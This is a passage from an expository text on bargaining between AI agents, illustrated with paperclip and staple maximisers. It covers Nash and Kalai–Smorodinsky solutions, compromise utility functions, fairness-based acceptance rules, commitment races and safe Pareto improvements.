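| Paperclip maximiser defects a quarter of the time, the other always cooperates | 3.25 | 2.25 | **Yes** | Yes |

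An agreement in this game is efficient if at least one player always cooperates. The efficient agreements that both players prefer to mutual defection range from just over 1 paperclip and just under 4.33 staples to just under 3.33 paperclips and just over 2 staples, and include mutual cooperation.

Paperclips and staples have no common unit of value, so the fact that each agent gets 3 from mutual cooperation is not a reason to choose it. The staple maximiser could point out that it gains only 1 over mutual defection, while the paperclip maximiser gains 2.

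### Nash's bargaining solution

John Nash proposed the best-known selection rule in 1950. Write u₁ and u₂ for the payoffs the players get from an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ for what they get if they fail to agree. The players should choose the agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

Take mutual defection as the result of failing to agree, so d₁ is 1 and d₂ is 2. If the paperclip maximiser always cooperates and the staple maximiser defects with probability p, they get 3 − 3p and 3 + 2p. The product is

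(2 − 3p)(1 + 2p) = 2 + p − 6p²,

which is highest when p is 1/12. The staple maximiser should therefore defect one time in twelve, which gives 2.75 paperclips and about 3.17 staples. Agreements in which the paperclip maximiser defects instead all have a product below 2.

Nash showed that this is the only rule with four properties. It always picks an efficient outcome, and it treats the players equally when their positions are symmetric. Changing the units doesn't change the outcome, since counting staples in thousands multiplies every product by the same number. Removing an agreement that the players wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the outcome either.

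Critics have mostly attacked the last property. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced it in 1975 and derived a rule that gives each player the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Each maximiser could gain at most 7/3 over mutual defection, so the rule gives them equal gains of 1.4. The staple maximiser then defects a fifth of the time, which yields 2.4 paperclips and 3.4 staples. It would prefer this rule to Nash's, and the paperclip maximiser would prefer Nash's. Agents can therefore disagree about which rule to use in the same way that they disagree about which outcome to choose.

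To use either rule, the players must also know what will happen if they fail to agree. In a prisoner's dilemma they can expect mutual defection, but other games have no such obvious fallback. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. Each most wants to dare while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, ask whether both drivers would benefit from tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If each expects the other to swerve anyway, neither sees any benefit. A driver also has a reason to pretend to expect this, because the claim supports a demand for a better deal.

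### Merging into one agent

The two agents could also hand their decisions to a single new agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utility functions. In the uneven game, it would maximise paperclips + w × staples, where w is the weight on staples. Its choice depends on w as follows:

| Weight on a staple | What the merged agent chooses | Paperclips | Staples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Only the paperclip side defects | 4 | 0 |
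| Between 1/3 and 1.5 | Both sides cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Above 1.5 | Only the staple side defects | 0 | 5 |

The merged agent always acts efficiently, but the merger can leave one of the original agents worse off than mutual defection would. This happens to the paperclip maximiser when the weight is above 1.5. The agreements that Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule select are not in the table. The merged agent would accept them only at a weight of exactly 1.5. At that weight it is indifferent among all the agreements from 3 paperclips and 3 staples to 0 paperclips and 5 staples, so it would need a further rule to choose one.

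Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it) thought that very smart copies of one agent would merge in this way before making any observations, so they wouldn't need to bargain. They would weight each copy's utility by the probability of being that copy. He thought this hardly counted as trade, since an agent is only choosing its own policy for the positions it might occupy.

The argument gives a definite answer for two copies that each want dollars in their own wallet. Each has an even chance of being either copy, and both goals are measured in dollars, so the two wallets get equal weight. The paperclip and staple maximisers can share all their code except the goal, but an agent that hasn't yet read its goal also needs an exchange rate between paperclips and staples. If it counts one paperclip as equal to one staple, both cooperate. If the factory makes a thousand staples for each one in the table, the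 same rule gives the staple side a weight of 1,000, and the paperclip maximiser gets nothing. Slepnev said that trade between agents with different code was much harder and that nobody could yet formalise it.

### Oesterheld's compromise utility function

Oesterheld faced the same problem in his work on cooperation between distant civilisations, which can't negotiate. He suggests that each agent adopt a *compromise utility function* and act on it, expecting agents that reason alike to adopt the same one. His only condition is that if every agent likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise must rank the first at least as high. The economist John Harsanyi proved that any compromise that meets this condition is a weighted sum of the agents' utility functions. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, and even allows an agent to put all the weight on its own goals.

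Oesterheld argues against agents giving their own utility extra weight. Suppose two agents in symmetric positions each choose between taking 1 unit of utility and giving the other 1.1. If both count their own utility double, both take, and each gets 1 when it could have had 1.1. He is moderately confident that biased weights always lose some gains in this way, but has no proof.

Impartial weights are hard to define, however. If every utility function gets a weight of 1, the outcome depends on the units chosen for each function, as with the staples. One could instead rescale each function so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1. In the uneven game, this gives staples a weight of 0.8 relative to paperclips, and both agents cooperate. But Oesterheld describes cases where this method leaves someone worse off than they would be without a compromise. A millionaire who merges goals with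 a beggar this way devotes half her resources to his wishes and gets little in return. An agent that cares mainly about one rarely attainable state also does badly, because everyday choices barely change its rescaled utility, so the other agents' goals nearly always prevail.

Oesterheld therefore prefers weights that give every agent the same expected gain from the compromise. The result still depends on the units used to measure each agent's gains. In the uneven game, the staple maximiser defects a fifth of the time if gains are equal in the table's units. If two staples count as one paperclip, it defects three-eighths of the time, which yields 1.875 paperclips and 3.75 staples. Oesterheld thinks a mistake about units does less harm here than with unweighted sums, because every agent still gains something. He leaves open whether agents with more resources should gain more, and what baseline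 the gains should be measured against.

In some cases no weights work. Three players in one of his examples own two strawberry cakes and four vanilla cakes between them. The first likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, the second likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and the third likes both equally. Many ways of sharing the cakes would leave all three better off than keeping their own. But maximising a weighted sum gives all the strawberry cake to whoever has the highest weighted value for it, and does the same with the vanilla. At least one player therefore gets no cake, unless two players' weighted values for the same flavour are equal.

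The weights can also look wrong once the agents learn more. Suppose two agents are about to share control of a cake machine, and don't yet know whether it makes strawberry or vanilla cakes. Agent 1 values strawberry at 2 and vanilla at 1, and agent 2 does the reverse. Each will be able to send either one cake to itself or 1.2 cakes to the other. They agree to maximise the sum of their utilities, weighted equally, and then learn that the machine makes vanilla. Under the agreement, agent 2 receives all 2.2 cakes, so agent 1 would like to change the weights.

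If both flavours were equally likely at the start, though, each agent expects 2.2 from the original agreement. Each expects only 1.8 if they change the weights when they learn the flavour, so that each sends cake to the other, and 1.5 with no compromise. Oesterheld concludes that agents should fix the weights before they learn such facts and then keep those weights.

### Agents with different ideas of fairness

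These rules don't help much if the two agents use different ones. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, asks how an agent should treat another that disagrees with it about fairness, without trying to define fairness itself. Suppose two agents play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, and one thinks a total of 12 each is fair. The other offers a deal that gives the first agent 9 and itself 14. Both would get 8 if they defected in every round, so the first agent gains by accepting. But if other agents know that it accepts such offers, they will offer it nothing better.

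His principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one. The first agent could therefore accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other. The other agent might think 11 and 13 would have been fair, but it gains nothing from this view, since it would have got 12 by agreeing to the first agent's terms.

Yudkowsky (2016), *Ultimatum Game*, turns the principle into a rule about probabilities. A proposer suggests how to split $10, and a responder accepts or leaves both with nothing. If the responder refuses everything below $5, a one-cent disagreement about what is fair can leave both with nothing. If it accepts everything, proposers will offer it $1. So when the proposer demands $6 for itself, the responder should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so it would do better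 to offer the fair split.

Yudkowsky suggests accepting an offer of q dollars, when q is below 5, with probability

(5/(10 − q))^1.01.

The table compares this rule with acceptance rates from an experiment with human responders.

| Offer | Accepted under the rule | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 96% |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 | 79% |
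| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 | 45% |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 | 27% |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 | 20% |

People punish low offers much more severely than the rule prescribes. This may make sense if some responders are too lenient. Suppose most responders accept $3 with probability 0.7, so proposers who offer it average $4.90. If more than one responder in fourteen instead accepts it with probability 0.9, the average rises above $5 and low offers become worthwhile. How far below 5/6 the acceptance probability should be therefore depends on who else is in the population.

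The rule's drawback is that some agreements fail even when both sides are honest. After an offer of $4, both get nothing about one time in six. In the uneven game, suppose the paperclip maximiser considers mutual cooperation fair, while the staple maximiser sincerely proposes 2.4 paperclips and 3.4 staples. The proposal raises the staple maximiser's gain over mutual defection from 1 to 1.4, so the paperclip maximiser accepts with a probability just below 5/7. On average they get slightly less than 2 paperclips and 3 staples. Both would have done better if the paperclip maximiser had accepted with certainty.

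In reply to the 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful rule under which each player gets what the other considers that player's fair share, which here means 2.4 paperclips and 3 staples. Neither agent can gain by exaggerating its own claim, because its claim affects only what the other receives. One commenter objected that, for the same reason, a spiteful agent could declare that the other deserves almost nothing and lose nothing by it. Under Yudkowsky's version, any unfair demand leaves the agent making it slightly worse off, which deters even an agent that mildly enjoys harming the other.

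Armstrong earlier proved that no bargaining rule can always reach an efficient outcome and also give agents no reason to lie about their utility functions, so some waste may be unavoidable. Yudkowsky designed his rule to waste as little as possible while keeping the incentives right. He presents it informally and notes that nobody has derived it from a formal decision theory.

DiGiovanni doubts that the rule would settle bargaining between strangers, because it relies on the other agent adjusting to it. An agent following the rule fixes its policy without regard to the other's, to avoid exploitation. The other agent may reason the same way, fix a larger demand, and count on most opponents to give in. Two agents that share a decision theory may still not converge on one rule, since they may model the situation differently or notice different evidence. The best way to bargain also depends on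 whom an agent expects to meet, so agents with different histories may learn different methods.

### The race to commit first

Conditional programs turn the uneven game into a contest over terms. Suppose each agent can submit a program that insists on a favourable deal or one that accepts whatever the other insists on. The paperclip maximiser's favourable deal lets it defect a quarter of the time, and the staple maximiser's lets it defect half the time. If both accept, they cooperate, and if both insist, they defect. The payoffs, with paperclips first, are:

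| | Staple maximiser accepts | Staple maximiser insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip maximiser accepts** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 4 |
| **Paperclip maximiser insists** | 3.25, 2.25 | 1, 2 |

This is a game of Chicken. Each agent does best by insisting if the other accepts, and by accepting if the other insists. An agent that visibly commits to insisting before the other has decided therefore gets its way. Kokotajlo (2019) warns in *The Commitment Races problem* that this makes agents who care only about consequences want to commit as early as possible, and that committing too early can end in disaster.

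Updateless decision theory might seem to remove the need to commit early. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looked best before it received any information, so it can act at any time as if it had committed at the start. If the paperclip maximiser is updateless and the staple maximiser just responds to what it sees, the paperclip maximiser can insist and get 3.25. An updateless agent also won't give in when it learns that the other has already insisted, if its original policy was to ignore such moves.

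When both agents are updateless, neither lets the other's demand influence its own, so each has to rely on its prior beliefs. In the table above, the paperclip maximiser insists if it thinks the chance that the other will insist is below one-third, and the staple maximiser insists if it thinks that chance is below 80%. Suppose the paperclip maximiser puts the chance at 20% and the staple maximiser puts it at 50%. Both then insist, and the result is mutual defection. Each acted reasonably given its beliefs, and DiGiovanni points out that capable agents won't necessarily avoid conflict just because it harms everyone.

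Abram Demski argues that updateless reasoning doesn't extend from one agent to several. It lets one agent coordinate with itself across different situations because all its versions start from the same prior beliefs, which two separate agents don't share. People who share a world come to hold similar beliefs by learning about it, but an updateless agent sets aside what it has learned when it chooses a policy. Demski describes two such agents as racing to make the least informed decision, because each wants to settle its policy before the other does. But choosing a whole policy takes more thought than choosing one act.

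The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally claimed that an agent could escape another agent's influence by committing before simulating that agent. Its author later found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and now claims only that the proposal could stop slightly incompatible commitments from escalating into disaster.

### Safe Pareto improvements

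Agents that can't agree on an outcome may still agree to make every outcome less bad. A *Pareto improvement* makes at least one player better off and none worse off. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced *safe* Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that the players can expect to leave them no worse off, however they would have played the original.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate the idea with a version of Chicken in which player 2 has a third move, "concede". Conceding gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 always does better by swerving, so both players expect it never to concede. The players agree to replace the game with a *token game*. Each secretly writes "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper, and the two slips determine which real moves they make and how much one pays the other. For example, if player 1 writes "dare" and player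 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 3, leaving player 1 with 5 and player 2 with 3.

| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This rescaling doesn't change the players' preferences, so a player who would have dared in the original game has the same reasons to write "dare" now. Whatever pair of choices the players would have made, neither does worse in the token game and at least one does better. They don't have to agree on who should swerve or who probably would.

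For this guarantee to hold, the players must be able to make binding joint commitments and, in this example, to transfer utility without loss. They must never choose a move that another move always beats, and they must play two games the same way if the games differ only in names and units. The relabelling argument relied on a similar assumption about a shared procedure, but here each player only has to treat its own situation consistently, so the two players needn't reason alike.

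Safe improvements of this kind don't always exist. The contest between insisting and accepting has three efficient outcomes, none of which can improve for one player without getting worse for the other, so the token game would have to leave all three as they are. But a rescaling that leaves two of a player's payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged, so the fourth outcome, mutual defection, stays as bad as before. According to the paper's theorems, burning utility or transferring it between the players wouldn't help either.

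The players might still be able to sell the risk of conflict to an outsider. In ordinary Chicken with the payoffs above and no option to concede, every outcome except a crash gives the players 6 in total. They could promise an outside investor 24 if both write "dare". If both did, they would avoid the real crash, split the 6 and pay the investor 24, leaving each with −9, as in the original game. So the incentives are the same, but the players keep the price the investor paid. If the investor expects each player to dare with probability 1/6, the promise is worth two-thirds. The players must not learn the price before they choose, because it would reveal what the investor expects, and they must not drive the price up by making other commitments before the sale.

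*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) broadens the definition to include programs that *renegotiate*. Each player submits a default program and an instruction for what to do if the defaults produce an inefficient result. If both players' programs can renegotiate, they replace that result with one that is better for both. For any pair of default programs, renegotiation leaves neither player worse off.

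Players might choose different defaults, however, if failing to agree were less bad for them. Suppose renegotiation would raise the payoffs from mutual defection in the contest above from 1 and 2 to 1.3 and 2.1. The paperclip maximiser would then insist if it thought the other was less than five-ninths likely to insist, whereas before the threshold was one-third. DiGiovanni raises this worry about an earlier suggestion by Yudkowsky, in which two bargainers make a series of counteroffers, each worse for both sides, until their offers meet. An agent that expects its opponent to back down may refuse to take part, because a better fallback would encourage the opponent to demand more. The opponent could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if the agent had refused.

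To find out how often safe improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Token games with payments offered safe improvements much more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. But many games have more than one safe improvement, and the players may prefer different ones. They then have to bargain over which to adopt, and if they fail to agree, they play the original game. Allowing payments tended to make this bargaining harder, because payments let the players shift gains from one to the other.
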